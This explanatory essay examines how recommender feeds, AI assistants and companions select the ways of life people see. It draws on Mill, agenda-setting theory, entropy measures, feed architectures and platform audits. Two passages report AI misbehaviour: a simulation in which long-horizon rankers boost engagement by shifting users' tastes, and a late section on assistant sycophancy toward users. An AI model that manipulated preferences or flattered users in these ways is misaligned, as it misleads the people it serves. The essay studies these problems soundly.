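# How AI Selects the Ways of Life People Encounter

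## Ways of life that exist and ways of life that people see

A way of life is a lasting pattern of work, relationships, belief, place and daily activity that a person could adopt as a whole or in large part. Examples include running a family farm, living in a religious order, and moving from city to city for contract work. Nobody tries more than a few, and people learn about others from relatives, neighbours, schools, books, films and, increasingly, software that selects which lives each person sees.

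The selection matters because people form wishes about lives they have heard of, compare their own life with those, and then approve of their own or try to change it. If the selection is lopsided, the comparison behind their approval is lopsided too. Moral philosophers have long asked how much such approval should count as evidence, and the best-known answer comes from Victorian England.

### Why approval counts as evidence

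In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed a test for whether one pleasure is better in kind than another. If all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer one, apart from any feeling that they ought to, that one is more desirable. The judges must be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures, and the majority decides if they disagree. Mill also applied the test to whole "modes of existence", but only to judge how agreeable a life is to live, apart from its morality and consequences.

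Mill thought the only way to compare two lives is to ask people who have lived both, just as only people who have felt two pains can say which is sharper. So the contentment of someone who knows only one life is weak evidence that it is the better one. If a satisfied fool or pig disagrees with Socrates, Mill wrote, it is because "they only know their own side of the question".

Mill considered the objection that many people begin with high aspirations and sink into indolence, so they have known both lives and have apparently picked the worse. He replied that they never made such a choice. The capacity for nobler feelings, he wrote, is "a very tender plant" that dies when a person's work and company give it no exercise. Such people turn to inferior pleasures because these are "the only ones to which they have access", or the only ones they can still enjoy. A problem with this reply is that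 it lets a defender of the test disqualify any judge with an unwelcome verdict by saying that she has lost the capacity for the alternative. But Mill's point about access holds even without a doctrine of higher pleasures, because a preference formed with access to few options is weak evidence about the options a person lacked.

Four years earlier, in *On Liberty* (1859), Mill had described how people learn about the alternatives. He wanted people to be free to try "different experiments of living", so that practice could show what each mode of life is worth. He expected a few experimenters to find practices worth copying, and he held that the first service original people do for others is to open their eyes. He also thought people were too different for a single pattern of life to suit them all. He argued that it is harder to fit a man with a life than with boots, and even boots must be made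 to his measure or chosen from "a whole warehouseful".

Both arguments assume that people will encounter alternative ways of life. The competent judge must know both lives, and an experiment in living teaches only those who hear of it. Mill did worry that the range of alternatives was shrinking. He complained that his contemporaries "exercise choice only among things commonly done", and that they read and saw the same things and took their opinions from newspapers. He blamed custom, public opinion, commerce, schooling and better communications. These causes are diffuse, and he does not say who selects what the judges experience, or how their verdict is affected if the selector has a stake in it.

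The gap between the ways of life that exist and those people see is serious when people judge whole lives. A person can try two pleasures in an afternoon, but nobody can spend the same forty years as both a monk and a merchant. People who judge ways of life therefore rely on short trials, memory and, above all, testimony and portrayals that someone or something has selected.

### What is open and what is seen

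A thirty-year-old hospital nurse in a provincial town could stay where she is, retrain as a midwife, take a post on a remote island, cut her hours and move in with her ageing parents, or join a cooperative farm twenty miles away that is looking for members. These lives belong to her *available set*, the ways of life she could take up, whether or not she knows of them. Her *encountered set*, often called the menu, consists of the ways of life she has seen or heard about, each with the prominence it had. Hers might consist of the hospital career, seen in great detail; the island post, heard about in one colleague's anecdote; and the lives of rich families, watched for several hundred hours on television.

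The two sets only partly overlap. The rich family's life is in her encountered set although she has no way of taking it up. It still occupies her attention and may change her idea of what is normal. The cooperative farm is in her available set, but she has never heard of it, so she can't want it or turn it down. Her contentment with nursing is therefore not evidence of how the two compare.

A *curator* is anyone or anything that selects, orders and presents the ways of life a person encounters, whether intentionally or not. Parents, priests, newspaper editors, careers advisers and ranking algorithms are all curators. The term is not a criticism, since no one has time to hear about everything and so everyone has curators.

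Curation is easy to confuse with censorship. A censor forbids or removes something, which leaves traces such as a rule, a banned book, and usually an author who resents the ban. A curator can leave something out without forbidding it. The cooperative farm never comes up, though it may have a website and an open day every spring, and the nurse would find both within a minute if she knew to search.

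Curation also differs from a lack of options. In the second case, the farm may have closed, or the nurse may be unable to afford the drop in income. Money, law or new institutions can fix that, but presenting the alternatives better cannot. In a case of curation, the farm has places and she has the means to go. The two problems can make each other worse. A way of life that few people see attracts few recruits, and in time it may no longer be available to anyone.

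### Software as a curator

A *recommender system* is software that picks and ranks items for each user from a large collection, usually by predicting how the user will respond. The feeds of Instagram and Facebook work this way. Meta owns both, and Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that an average of 3.64 billion people a day used its apps in the third quarter of 2026. That count includes people who only exchange messages on WhatsApp or Messenger, and it does not cover other companies' feeds.

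*AI assistants* are programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. Someone who asks an assistant what she could do after losing her job gets a menu of a few possibilities. In the United States, 49% of adults use AI chatbots, according to *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026).

An *AI companion* is a conversational AI that a user treats as a friend, partner or confidant. The polling company Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 young people online in 2026 and found that 33% had one (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). About 93% of the respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so at least three-quarters of those with a companion also had such a friend. For them, the companion is one of several sources of ideas about how to live.

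*Personalised media* are text, images, sound or video that software generates or alters for a particular viewer. A recommender system can show the nurse a film about island life only if somebody has made one, whereas a generator can make the film on request and put her own face in it. Data on written text give a rough idea of how many people generated media already reach. According to Southern, 60% of American adults read AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's software writes above search results. Those summaries respond more to the query than to the person, so the figure is at best indirect evidence of how many people see personalised media.

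### Control of the menu and control of the agenda

Tristan Harris (2016) gave the worry about such software its best-known wording in *How Technology is Hijacking Your Mind*: "If You Control the Menu, You Control the Choices". Harris had been a design ethicist at Google and, before that, a magician. He wrote that magicians let people choose freely among options arranged so that the magician wins whatever they pick. He added that people given a menu rarely ask what is missing from it, why it holds these options, what its provider wants, or whether it serves the need they came with or distracts from it.

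Harris's main example is a group of friends on a Tuesday night who want to keep talking. They open Yelp, an app that lists local businesses, and are soon comparing photographs of cocktails. Across the street, a band is playing in a park and a pop-up gallery is serving crepes and coffee, but neither is in the app, and the friends are looking at their phones. According to Harris, the list led the friends to believe it showed every place they could go, and to ask which bar has good pictures instead of where they could keep talking. A longer list would not have fixed the second problem, and Harris insists that the menu with the most choices may not be the most empowering one.

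The slogan overstates the case. A magician's trick works because every option suits the magician, but few real menus are that restrictive; the friends could have looked up from their phones. Harris gives examples but doesn't measure how often people are steered. His examples also concern an evening out, an email or a date, where a mistake does little harm. Extending his argument to ways of life is an inference. A life builds up from many small selections of jobs, partners and places, and if the same kind of software supplies most of those menus, a modest slant in each could add up. The essay doesn't supply the evidence about behaviour needed to tell whether it does.

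Political scientists had argued over a similar idea half a century earlier, in a dispute that Steven Lukes (2021) recounts in *Power*, first published in 1974. Robert Dahl had studied New Haven by recording, for each decision, who proposed the measures that passed and who blocked the proposals of others. Different groups prevailed on different issues, and Dahl concluded that power in the city was widely spread.

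In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz (1963) objected that such a record omits everything that never came to a decision. They called it "nondecision-making" when a group confines decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. A group that can do this may lose half the council votes without giving up anything it cares about. Frank Baumgartner, in *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective*, restates the implication that a system with a restricted agenda can keep the appearance of democratic debate while an elite runs it. In much the same way, a person may choose freely and often from a menu of ways of life that differ in every respect except the one that would trouble the curator.

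Lukes thought Bachrach and Baratz had stopped too early, because they still looked for a grievance, even a muffled one, and if they found none, presumed that people agreed with the existing order. He argued that the most effective power prevents grievances from arising by shaping people's perceptions and preferences until they accept their place, for instance because "they can see or imagine no alternative to it". He named the mass media, upbringing and the control of information as its everyday forms. He also thought institutions could keep issues out of sight without any individual deciding to. The nurse who has never heard of the farm has no grievance about it, so by the older tests no power has been exercised over her.

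The political scientist Nelson Polsby had objected to this kind of view before Lukes wrote. If an analyst may declare that contented people have "real" interests they do not recognise, he argued, nothing those people say can count against the analyst. Lukes replied that people must identify those interests themselves, choosing under conditions of relative autonomy, and that claims about them must be open to refutation. This reply helps somewhat, since one can at least ask what the nurse would say after a month on the farm. But someone would also have to select the options she chooses from when identifying her real interests.

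Curation is also a broader notion than power in Lukes's sense. For him, A exercises power over B only when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. A curator who leaves out the farm may not harm the nurse if she would have hated it, but her approval of a life is still weaker evidence that the life is good for her. In the extreme case, manufactured endorsement, she would have approved whether or not it was good for her. Personalised curation also differs from politics in practice. A town council has one agenda that every resident can read and complain about, whereas personalised feeds and conversations give each user a separate one, and two neighbours may never discover that theirs differ.

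### How much of each life a person sees

A list of the lives somebody has heard of says little about her encountered set, because prominence varies so much. A better description starts from *exposure shares*. Take all the attention a person gives to portrayals of ways of life, and let pᵢ be the fraction that goes to way of life i. The shares add up to 1. Their spread has a standard measure, the entropy

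H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

in which ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over every way of life with a share above zero. H is zero when one life takes all the attention, and for a given number of lives it is largest when the shares are equal.

Entropy alone is awkward to read. With ten equally prominent lives H is 2.30, and with twenty it is 3.00, a rise of 30% for twice the variety. Ecologists met the same difficulty in counting species. Jost, in *Entropy and diversity*, argues that an entropy is not itself a diversity and that researchers should convert it into an effective number of species. For ways of life the conversion is the same:

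effective number = exp(H)

The result is the number of equally prominent ways of life that would give the same diversity as the actual shares. Twenty equally prominent ways of life now score 20, and ten score 10.

Suppose a person sees ten ways of life, one with 82% of her attention and nine with 2% each. The large share contributes −0.82 × ln 0.82, or 0.163. Each small share contributes −0.02 × ln 0.02, or 0.078, for a total of 0.704 across the nine. H is therefore 0.867, and exp(0.867) is about 2.4. A curator could truthfully say that she was shown all ten, but what she saw was only as diverse as two or three ways of life with equal shares of her attention.

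| Exposure shares | Ways of life shown | Entropy H | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 10% each | 10 | 2.30 | 10 |
| One at 50%, nine at about 5.6% each | 10 | 1.79 | 6 |
| One at 82%, nine at 2% each | 10 | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| One at 97%, three at 1% each | 4 | 0.17 | 1.2 |

The last row comes from an ecological example in *Diversity, entropy and the effective number of species* (2025), which describes a predator that eats whatever prey it meets. In its habitat, 97% of the prey animals belong to one species, and three other species make up 1% each. Although four species are present, the predator's diet is only slightly more diverse than a diet of one species. A viewer who watches whatever the feed shows next is in a similar position.

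A typical American teenager spends about eight hours a day with screen media for entertainment, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Much of that time goes to media that portray no particular way of life. If all of it went to media that did, in the proportions of the 82% example, one way of life would take up more than six and a half hours a day and each of the others less than ten minutes.

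The effective number also depends on whether the shares are averaged over all users or measured for each user separately. If there are ten users and ten ways of life, and each user gives 82% of her attention to a different life and 2% to each of the other nine, then each life gets 10% of the group's total attention. The effective number is 10 for the group but only 2.4 for each user. A company could therefore publish a high figure for its platform as a whole even if none of its users saw much variety. Mill feared a public that all read the same things, but in this example people see very different things from one another and each still sees little besides one life.

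The effective number measures only the encountered set. A life with no exposure adds nothing to the sum, so a person who sees ten lives equally scores 10 whether her available set contains ten lives or four hundred. Lives she could never take up raise the score as much as lives she could.

The effective number also doesn't account for how similar the options are. Ten equally prominent lives score 10 even if nine of them are office careers in different cities. If those nine are counted as one way of life, the shares become 90% and 10%, and the effective number falls to about 1.4. The formula doesn't determine which count is right. Ecologists have devised measures that include the similarity between species, but to use them for ways of life, someone would first have to judge how similar life in a fishing village is to life in a monastery.

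The values pᵢ also don't capture how each way of life is portrayed. A tenth of a person's attention may go to religious communities but consist entirely of films about cults, or farms may appear only as the place where a character's marriage fails. Such framing changes how people judge a way of life without changing any pᵢ.

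## How recommender systems select the lives people see

On a feed, exposure shares result from many small decisions about single items. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe one of China's largest short-video platforms, where a typical user receives about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds. A series of calculations selects the videos each time she opens the app or swipes for more, so she can see a great deal of city life and very little farming without anyone having decided that she should.

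### From billions of videos to the top of a feed

The series begins with *candidate retrieval*, which narrows the stock to the items worth scoring. The Chinese platform narrows billions of videos to several million for each request. According to PPC Land, the social network X, formerly Twitter, released the code of its For You feed in January 2026. The documentation by X (2026) describes retrieval in more detail. Candidates come from accounts the user follows and from a search through everyone else's posts. For that search, one neural network turns the user's record of likes, replies and shares into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and another turns each post into one. The posts whose embeddings best match the user's become candidates. *PLUM* (2025) describes how YouTube also uses a language model to retrieve candidates.

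Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts she has blocked. X also removes posts above a certain age, so it can recommend posts about a way of life only while people keep writing them. A religious order whose members own no phones, for example, depends on visitors to post videos of it.

The next step is *prediction*. For each remaining post, X's model estimates how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions. Most are signs of interest, such as liking, replying, clicking, watching a video, lingering or following the author. Four are signs of dislike, such as muting the author or reporting the post. Video platforms also predict how long the user will watch.

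A weighted sum turns the predictions into one score:

score = Σ wₐ P(a)

Here P(a) is the predicted probability that the user takes action a, and wₐ is the weight the platform gives that action. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights. Luo and colleagues write that on the Chinese platform, the company's business goals determine the weights, and its income from advertising, gifts and sales depends on how much people use the app.

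The weights given to clicks and shares can determine which way of life ranks first. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the hospital nurse will click on a film about a penthouse and a 1% chance that the nurse will share it. For a film about the cooperative farm's open day, the chances are 8% and 4%. If a click counts 1 and a share counts 2, the penthouse scores 0.22 and the farm 0.16. If a share counts 5 instead, the penthouse scores 0.25 and the farm 0.28, so the farm ranks first even though the nurse and the films are the same.

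X's model scores each post without reference to the other candidates, so near-identical posts could fill the top places. *Re-ranking* adjusts the results to improve the list as a whole. X does this simply, by lowering the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, usually shows four videos on the first screen of its video search. According to *Dual-Rerank* (2026), its re-ranking model evaluates the whole page and has to finish in under 20 milliseconds. *TGR* (2026) describes a project at Tencent to replace retrieval, ranking and re-ranking with one generative model that produces the whole list.

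A feed's published code is not enough to show what the feed favours. X says it has removed most of its hand-written rules, so its feed could demote posts about farms without a line of code written to do so. A slant can come from the weights, or from the remaining adjustments, such as the one X makes to the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. It can also come from parameters the model has learned from users' behaviour, but reading the code does not reveal what those parameters favour. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* expresses doubt that a partial release will bring clarity, because the role of X's Grok model in setting priorities remains unclear.

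### Topic, creator and similar users

In these steps, the software works with posts, authors, actions and embeddings. It has no variable for a way of life, so users encounter one only through things that stand in for it.

Recommender systems select posts partly by topic. Life on a cooperative farm might enter a nurse's feed as videos about goats, timber frames or bread. If she watches the goats, she will get more goats, and she may never see how the members share money or what they do when one of them falls ill. The systems also select by creator. A person who films her own life well can make it prominent for millions of people, while a life that nobody presents well stays obscure. Finally, the systems rely on similarities between users. People with similar records of behaviour get similar embeddings and so tend to receive similar posts. If nobody like the nurse has watched anything about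 cooperative farms, she is unlikely to be shown the farm.

These stand-ins also weaken the safeguards. X's rule against repeated authors would allow a page of ten posts by ten different people who all live in penthouses. The software would count the page as varied, although its effective number of ways of life would be 1.

*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Google built in which a language model writes a "persona" for each eligible user of a video platform with billions of users. The model reads the titles of videos the person has watched, grouped by subject, and produces short labels for their existing interests. It then adds new topics related to each interest, and the platform retrieves videos that fit. In live tests, users were more satisfied and explored more.

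But the persona is a list of interests. Someone who watches videos on goats, home schooling and carpentry gets three labels. A human adviser might notice that together these interests suggest she wants to leave the city, and ask whether she could afford it. The design doesn't require the model to draw that conclusion, and the next stage searches for videos on the individual topics anyway. A language model could conceivably represent a way of life, since it can describe a monastery or a fishing village in words, which a system that uses only item numbers cannot do.

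### When the feed trains on its own results

Lin Zhixuan (a pseudonym), a Chinese school leaver choosing a university course in 2026, searched a short-video app for rankings of universities that teach artificial intelligence. Similar material then took over his page. He told *China Youth Daily* that he liked being understood but found it a nuisance that he could no longer see anything about other fields. Du (2026) reports his story in *当算法“秒懂”，92.8%受访青年有被“支配”的烦恼*, alongside a survey of 1,343 young people. Asked what they most disliked about algorithms in online services, 62.1% picked frequent recommendations of similar things. The survey ran through an online questionnaire site, so it is a poor guide to how common Lin's experience is.

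When a user searches for something or clicks on it, the platform predicts that they are more likely to click on similar items. The feed shows more of those items, the user clicks on some of them, and the platform retrains its models on those clicks. A subject that the feed rarely shows produces hardly any data, so the platform has no reason to change its low estimate of how likely the user is to click on it, even if that estimate is wrong. Luo and colleagues call this range of too little evidence the "inaction zone".

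Platforms try to escape it through *exploration*, which means showing users some lower-scoring items to learn how they respond. But exploration often stays near a user's existing interests. Google's persona model, for example, adds topics that are new to the user but related to what she already watches. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) points out that other exploration models are also limited because they learn from the moves users already make between interests on the platform. If few users go from hospital videos to farming videos, such a model is unlikely to suggest farming videos to the nurse.

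A small amount of exploration by a recommender system can change users' behavior for weeks. For a week in the spring of 2022, the Chinese platform gave a small boost between 1 and 5 a.m. to videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It chose the recipients at random, and each could get at most one boosted video. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users assigned to the boost with 100,000 who were not. The campaign backfired, raising late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the group assigned to the boost.

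The researchers attribute this to the platform having shown some people less celebrity material than they would have watched. When those users responded to the reminders, the software updated its estimates of their interests. Over the next eight weeks, games took up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations than in the comparison group. The share for books was 2.4% smaller, for rural and agricultural videos 1.5% smaller, and for videos on parenting and family 0.5% smaller. The rural share thus fell from 3.25% of recommendations to about 3.20%, which no user would notice. But only about 16% of the group saw a reminder because of the boost. If they accounted for the whole change, their rural share fell by roughly 9%.

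Luo and colleagues can't fully exclude the possibility that the celebrities simply made people like the app more, although live broadcasts, which lie outside the video recommender, gained nothing, which counts against this explanation. The experiment concerned celebrities and sleep, and nobody knows whether boosting one video about a cooperative farm would have changed anyone's feed. If Luo and colleagues' own explanation is right, people may want to see more of rarely shown subjects even though ordinary use of the app would never reveal this, and a change meant to have one effect may reduce how often people see something unrelated without anyone noticing.

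The user is learning as well, from what the feed gives her. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a person who does not know her own tastes and works them out from experience. Each experience is a bundle x of features, and her enjoyment of it is

u = α + x′β + ε

where β contains her true tastes, α is a known baseline and ε is chance variation. She estimates β by regression on everything she has experienced so far. If two features nearly always come together, she has trouble telling which one she likes. Suppose that almost every film the nurse sees about rural life features a couple with inherited money. She can enjoy all of them and still not know whether the attraction was the countryside or the money.

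In the model, when bundles are chosen without knowledge of a person's tastes, she learns those tastes most slowly if the bundles follow the already dominant pattern and fastest if they break up the usual combinations. The nurse would therefore learn more from a film about a poor couple on a farm than from a tenth film about a rich one. This mathematical result assumes that she draws sound statistical inferences and that her tastes stay fixed while she learns them, though many tastes change.

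### A taste that takes more than ten showings

A hypothetical user sees portrayals of two ways of life, A and B. She clicks on portrayals of A 8% of the time, however often she sees them. Portrayals of B are slow and unfamiliar. She clicks on them 4% of the time for the first ten showings and 12% afterwards, once she knows the people and understands what they are doing.

After n showings, A has earned 0.08n clicks on average. For n above ten, B has earned

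10 × 0.04 + (n − 10) × 0.12

The two are equal at n = 20, and from then on B is ahead.

| Showings of each | Expected clicks on A | Expected clicks on B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 8 | 11.2 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 119.2 |

A ranker that chooses after ten showings drops B. Over 1,000 showings, it gets about 39 fewer clicks than if it had kept B, and the user stops seeing the way of life she would have come to find more interesting.

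More data from the first ten showings does not help. When one user sees only ten showings, the result is mostly chance, since she would click on nothing 43% of the time for A and 66% of the time for B. A platform can pool 100,000 users like her, and their million observations would put B's click rate almost exactly at 4%. But that rate holds only for the first ten showings, and the large sample makes the wrong conclusion about later ones look reliable. Showing B only rarely has a similar weakness. If she receives 400 videos a day and B gets one in every thousand, she needs 25 days to reach the tenth showing, so a monthly review would contain almost nothing from the period when she likes it.

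*Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2022) studies the general problem of choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs grow. If the payoffs grow over time regardless of what is picked, always picking the option with the highest current payoff is optimal. If an option's payoff grows only when it is picked, as with B, that rule can fail, and the best policy is to pick the same option every time. In the example, a perfectly informed ranker would give all 1,000 showings to B, which gets the most clicks. Planning for later clicks therefore corrects the error about B, but it leaves the user with an effective number of 1, as narrow as a feed containing only A.

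The rise from 4% to 12% also doesn't show that B would be a good life for her. The click record would look the same whether she had come to understand B better or repetition had changed what she likes. In the first case, her later clicks are better evidence than her earlier ones.

### Rankers that plan ahead

To take later clicks into account, a ranker has to optimise over many showings. But it can then also increase total clicks by changing the user's tastes. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, because more material exists for them or because people who hold them click more predictably. If the feed can move a user towards such a taste, it will get more clicks from her later.

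*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examined this incentive in a simulation. The simulated users began with similar tastes and gradually adjusted them towards what they expected the feed to offer. Users whose tastes fell in either of two regions of the possible range chose less randomly, which made them easier to satisfy. The researchers compared a myopic ranker, which served users' current tastes, with one trained to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. They valued the items users chose according to three sets of tastes: those the users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed on a feed of random items.

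| Ranker | Value by tastes at the time | Value by starting tastes | Value by tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalised for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon ranker scored highest on engagement, the measure a company would normally use. It did so by moving users far from where they began, to content that had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The myopic ranker moved them in the same direction, but less. When the researchers added the other two measures to the training objective, engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28 and users stayed much closer to their starting point.

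This is weak evidence about real platforms. Carroll and colleagues designed the environment so that a long-horizon system would act on the incentive, and they say that real settings need not have this property. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of preferences occurs in practice. A random feed is a flawed comparison because random selection from a stock of videos favours whatever lives people film most. Penalising every departure from a person's starting tastes would penalise the nurse's growing interest in B. The researchers recognise this problem and reject the aim of keeping preferences static.

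In later models, users can limit the influence of recommendations by clicking less. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), simulated users who keep clicking at a fixed rate end up with opinions distributed much like the recommendations, while those who steadily reduce their clicking keep roughly the opinions they started with. Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, works out conditions under which a person who limits the drift in her opinions this way is better off even though she consumes less. Some people already try to limit the influence of recommendations. Lu Qi, a student in the Chinese newspaper report, switched off personalised recommendations because she wanted to see good material from outside what she knew. However, the models assume that recommendations shift opinions, so they cannot show how strongly real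 feeds do this.

### What test accounts receive

Outsiders can see little of a platform's models, so researchers often create accounts for invented people and record what appears in their feeds. This lets them observe the selection directly, but the researchers decide how the invented people behave.

ISD's *Men, algorithms and how YouTube shapes media consumption* (2026) tracked what YouTube recommended to three test accounts. ISD, which studies extremism, registered each account as an American man aged 29 or 30 and gave it one interest: cryptocurrency, the video game Minecraft or male stand-up comedians. Researchers watched and liked at least 150 videos per account, played the whole list three more times, and then recorded the homepage recommendations every fifteen minutes for two weeks. They collected about 24,500 recommendations and used software to group most of them by theme.

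Between 49% and 68% of each account's recommendations concerned the original interest or something close to it, though the study's summary gives the upper figure as 62%. The daily share never fell below 30%. Hobbies that ISD classed as traditionally masculine, such as cars, guns and gambling, made up 5 to 12%, and religion or spirituality 1 to 2%. News and politics accounted for 3 to 8%, and ISD found no discernible ideological bias in them. Fox News and the more liberal MSNBC appeared on all three accounts. The feeds did not lead the accounts to increasingly extreme material.

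ISD used at most twelve broad themes per account. If the gaming account's core interest counts as one theme at 68%, the effective number of topics is roughly 4 at most, reached when the other eleven themes split the rest equally. For an account at 49%, the maximum is about 6.8. The number of ways of life could be higher or lower than the number of topics, since a comedy video may not show anyone's way of life and a religious video may show one in full. The accounts also never clicked on a recommendation, so the study shows how a feed behaves after a strong initial signal of interest and no further response.

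Audits of feeds for teenagers have found sharper differences. *TikTok's drip-feed of misogyny forces boys and girls into separate online worlds* (2026), by the charity Plan International UK, describes six TikTok accounts for fictional boys and girls aged 13 to 16 with interests such as football, gaming, dance and music. Researchers used the accounts for up to twenty minutes a day over five days and engaged only with videos that fitted the assigned interests. The feeds became "clearly gendered within the first 20 minutes of use", according to Hits Radio's *Online feeds telling young people ‘how they should look and behave’*.

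Some of the material portrayed ways of life directly. Plan International UK's *Tackling online harm* mentions the "stay-at-home girlfriend", the "male provider" and expensive skincare routines. Boys' accounts received videos that glorified wealth, strength and keeping one's feelings to oneself. In the project's representative survey of 1,440 children aged 7 to 17, 70% of girls and 67% of boys said they regularly saw messages online about how they should look, behave or dress, or which careers and interests they should pursue.

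Plan International UK campaigns for stricter regulation of platforms. Six accounts, each used for at most 100 minutes, are also too few to support general claims. The design makes it hard to separate the effect of a user's sex from the effect of her interests. If the girls' accounts were used to watch more dance videos and the boys' accounts more football, that could explain why the feeds diverged. This would still be selection by stand-in, since a girl who likes dancing has not asked for a view on whether women should work. The survey does not depend on the accounts, but it covers everything children see online, including posts by friends.

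Baker, Ging and Andreasen (2024), at Dublin City University, had found a more extreme result two years earlier in *Recommending Toxicity*. They ran ten accounts on TikTok and YouTube Shorts, eight set up as boys aged 16 or 18 with assigned interests and two as controls. After 400 videos per phone, 76% of recommendations on TikTok and 78% on Shorts were in categories they classed as toxic, mainly videos of male influencers who preach dominance and anti-feminism. The researchers watched and liked every such video the feed offered, so the figures describe what a feed recommends to a boy who likes all of them. ISD's accounts did not respond to recommendations, and their feeds kept returning to the original interest. Both results are consistent with a feed that amplifies whatever gets a response, though the studies also differ in age group and video format.

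Careers are the part of a way of life that researchers can most easily look up by name. Kostadinovska and Hein, in *Occupational Visibility on YouTube*, searched YouTube for German job titles in 2025 and collected up to thirty results per search, for a total of 71,992 video records. German job titles usually have a masculine and a feminine form, and some also have a neutral one, so the same occupation can be searched for in up to three ways. The researchers used a clean browser with no account or history, so they measured search without personalisation, which is the part of YouTube least like a feed.

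The results show no simple pattern of bias, because whether men or women dominate an occupation does not predict how much the videos found with its feminine and masculine titles overlap. The counts imply that in specialist mechatronics, a field dominated by men, 62% of the videos found with the feminine title also came up for the masculine one. The figure was 58% in childcare and only 30% in assistant-level hairdressing, both dominated by women.

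The clearest difference was between neutral and gendered titles. In technical fields, a neutral title such as the name of the discipline brought up videos about degrees and universities, while the masculine and feminine titles brought up apprenticeships. A school leaver who types "mechatronics" may see a different route into work from one who types the word for a person who does the job, and neither will know that the wording made the difference. For several male-dominated occupations, neutral titles also brought up more videos with negative descriptions, perhaps because such titles bring up news and criticism. The study classified the videos by their titles and descriptions, and someone who watched them might have classified some differently.

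### Lives from outside the town

All these audits measure how narrow or slanted a feed is, but they don't compare it with what a teenager would see without it. She would still have her family, her school and her town, and those can be much narrower than her feed. A feed may give a gay boy in a village with no openly gay adults his first sight of two men running a household together. It may show a girl whose relatives all married at nineteen a woman who became a sailor.

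Plan International, the wider charity to which the British campaigners belong, has itself reported this benefit. It concluded from its research on girls and young women that social media and other online sources connect them with like-minded people around the world and give them information on topics that are taboo in their homes and communities (Plan International, 2022). It also found a great deal of misinformation and misogyny. Its conclusion covers everything online, including searches and private groups, so it does not show how much recommendations contributed. But a feed can show someone a way of life that she lacks the words to search for.

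Research on shopping and entertainment is also mixed. In their review, Luo and colleagues describe one line of work in which recommenders concentrate attention on best-sellers, and another in which they bring obscure items to people who want them. They write that recent field experiments suggest the outcome depends heavily on each system's design.

Measured by exposure shares, even a narrow feed can widen the range of lives a person sees. Suppose that one way of life makes up 97% of what a girl sees in her village, and three others make up 1% each. Her effective number offline is 1.2. One way of life makes up 82% of her feed, and nine others make up 2% each, for an effective number of 2.4. If she divides her attention equally between village and feed, and the feed shows only ways of life that her village lacks, her overall effective number is 3.4, higher than either alone.

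If the life dominating her feed is instead the one she already sees around her, her overall effective number falls to 1.8. That is still more than the village offers, but the feed adds much less. Recommender systems have some tendency to produce this second case. The Chinese platform takes a user's location into account when it scores videos, and retrieval favours videos watched by people with similar records, many of whom may live as she does. The boy in the village benefits more if he behaves on the app more like gay men elsewhere than like his neighbours, because the software can then find them for him before he knows what to look for.

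## How AI assistants, companions and generated media present possible lives

A feed can show a boy in a village two men running a household together before he has thought of looking for such a life. An AI assistant usually waits for a question, but he can ask it things he cannot ask a feed, such as what a room in the city costs or how other people came out to their parents. The assistant answers in a few paragraphs addressed only to him, which makes it harder to see what it left out.

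### From a list to an answer

Search engines and feeds rank items, so a user who doubts the first ten can scroll to the eleventh. An assistant's reply may name three possibilities or only one, without showing how the others would have ranked. Often no such ranking exists, because a language model writes its reply piece by piece, choosing each piece by how probable it is after the text so far. It can therefore name a career without comparing it with any other.

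The assistant may also draw on what it has stored about the user. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested two ways of doing this. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a language model for advice about relationships. One group's model received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long survey, and a third's received nothing. All three groups came to feel closer to the model and find it more useful, and these increases were no larger with personalisation. But the number of personal details in participants' messages grew faster when the model had summaries of earlier conversations, although these participants did not report disclosing more. The difference was small and comes from an exploratory analysis. If it holds up, an assistant that remembers earlier conversations will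 also gather more personal details to draw on later.

Training also encourages assistants to agree with their users. Developers tune assistants partly on people's judgements of which replies they prefer, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. The resulting habit of affirming whatever the user thinks is called *sycophancy*. A sycophantic assistant may tell a person that her plan is a good one, which a feed that caters to her tastes does not do. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had to remove affirming language from GPT-4o's replies in a second step to get a neutral model for comparison. They also let 500 people try agreeing, neutral and challenging versions without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to go on talking to the agreeing one. Those people tended to say that the agreeing version understood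 them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### "What should I do after school?"

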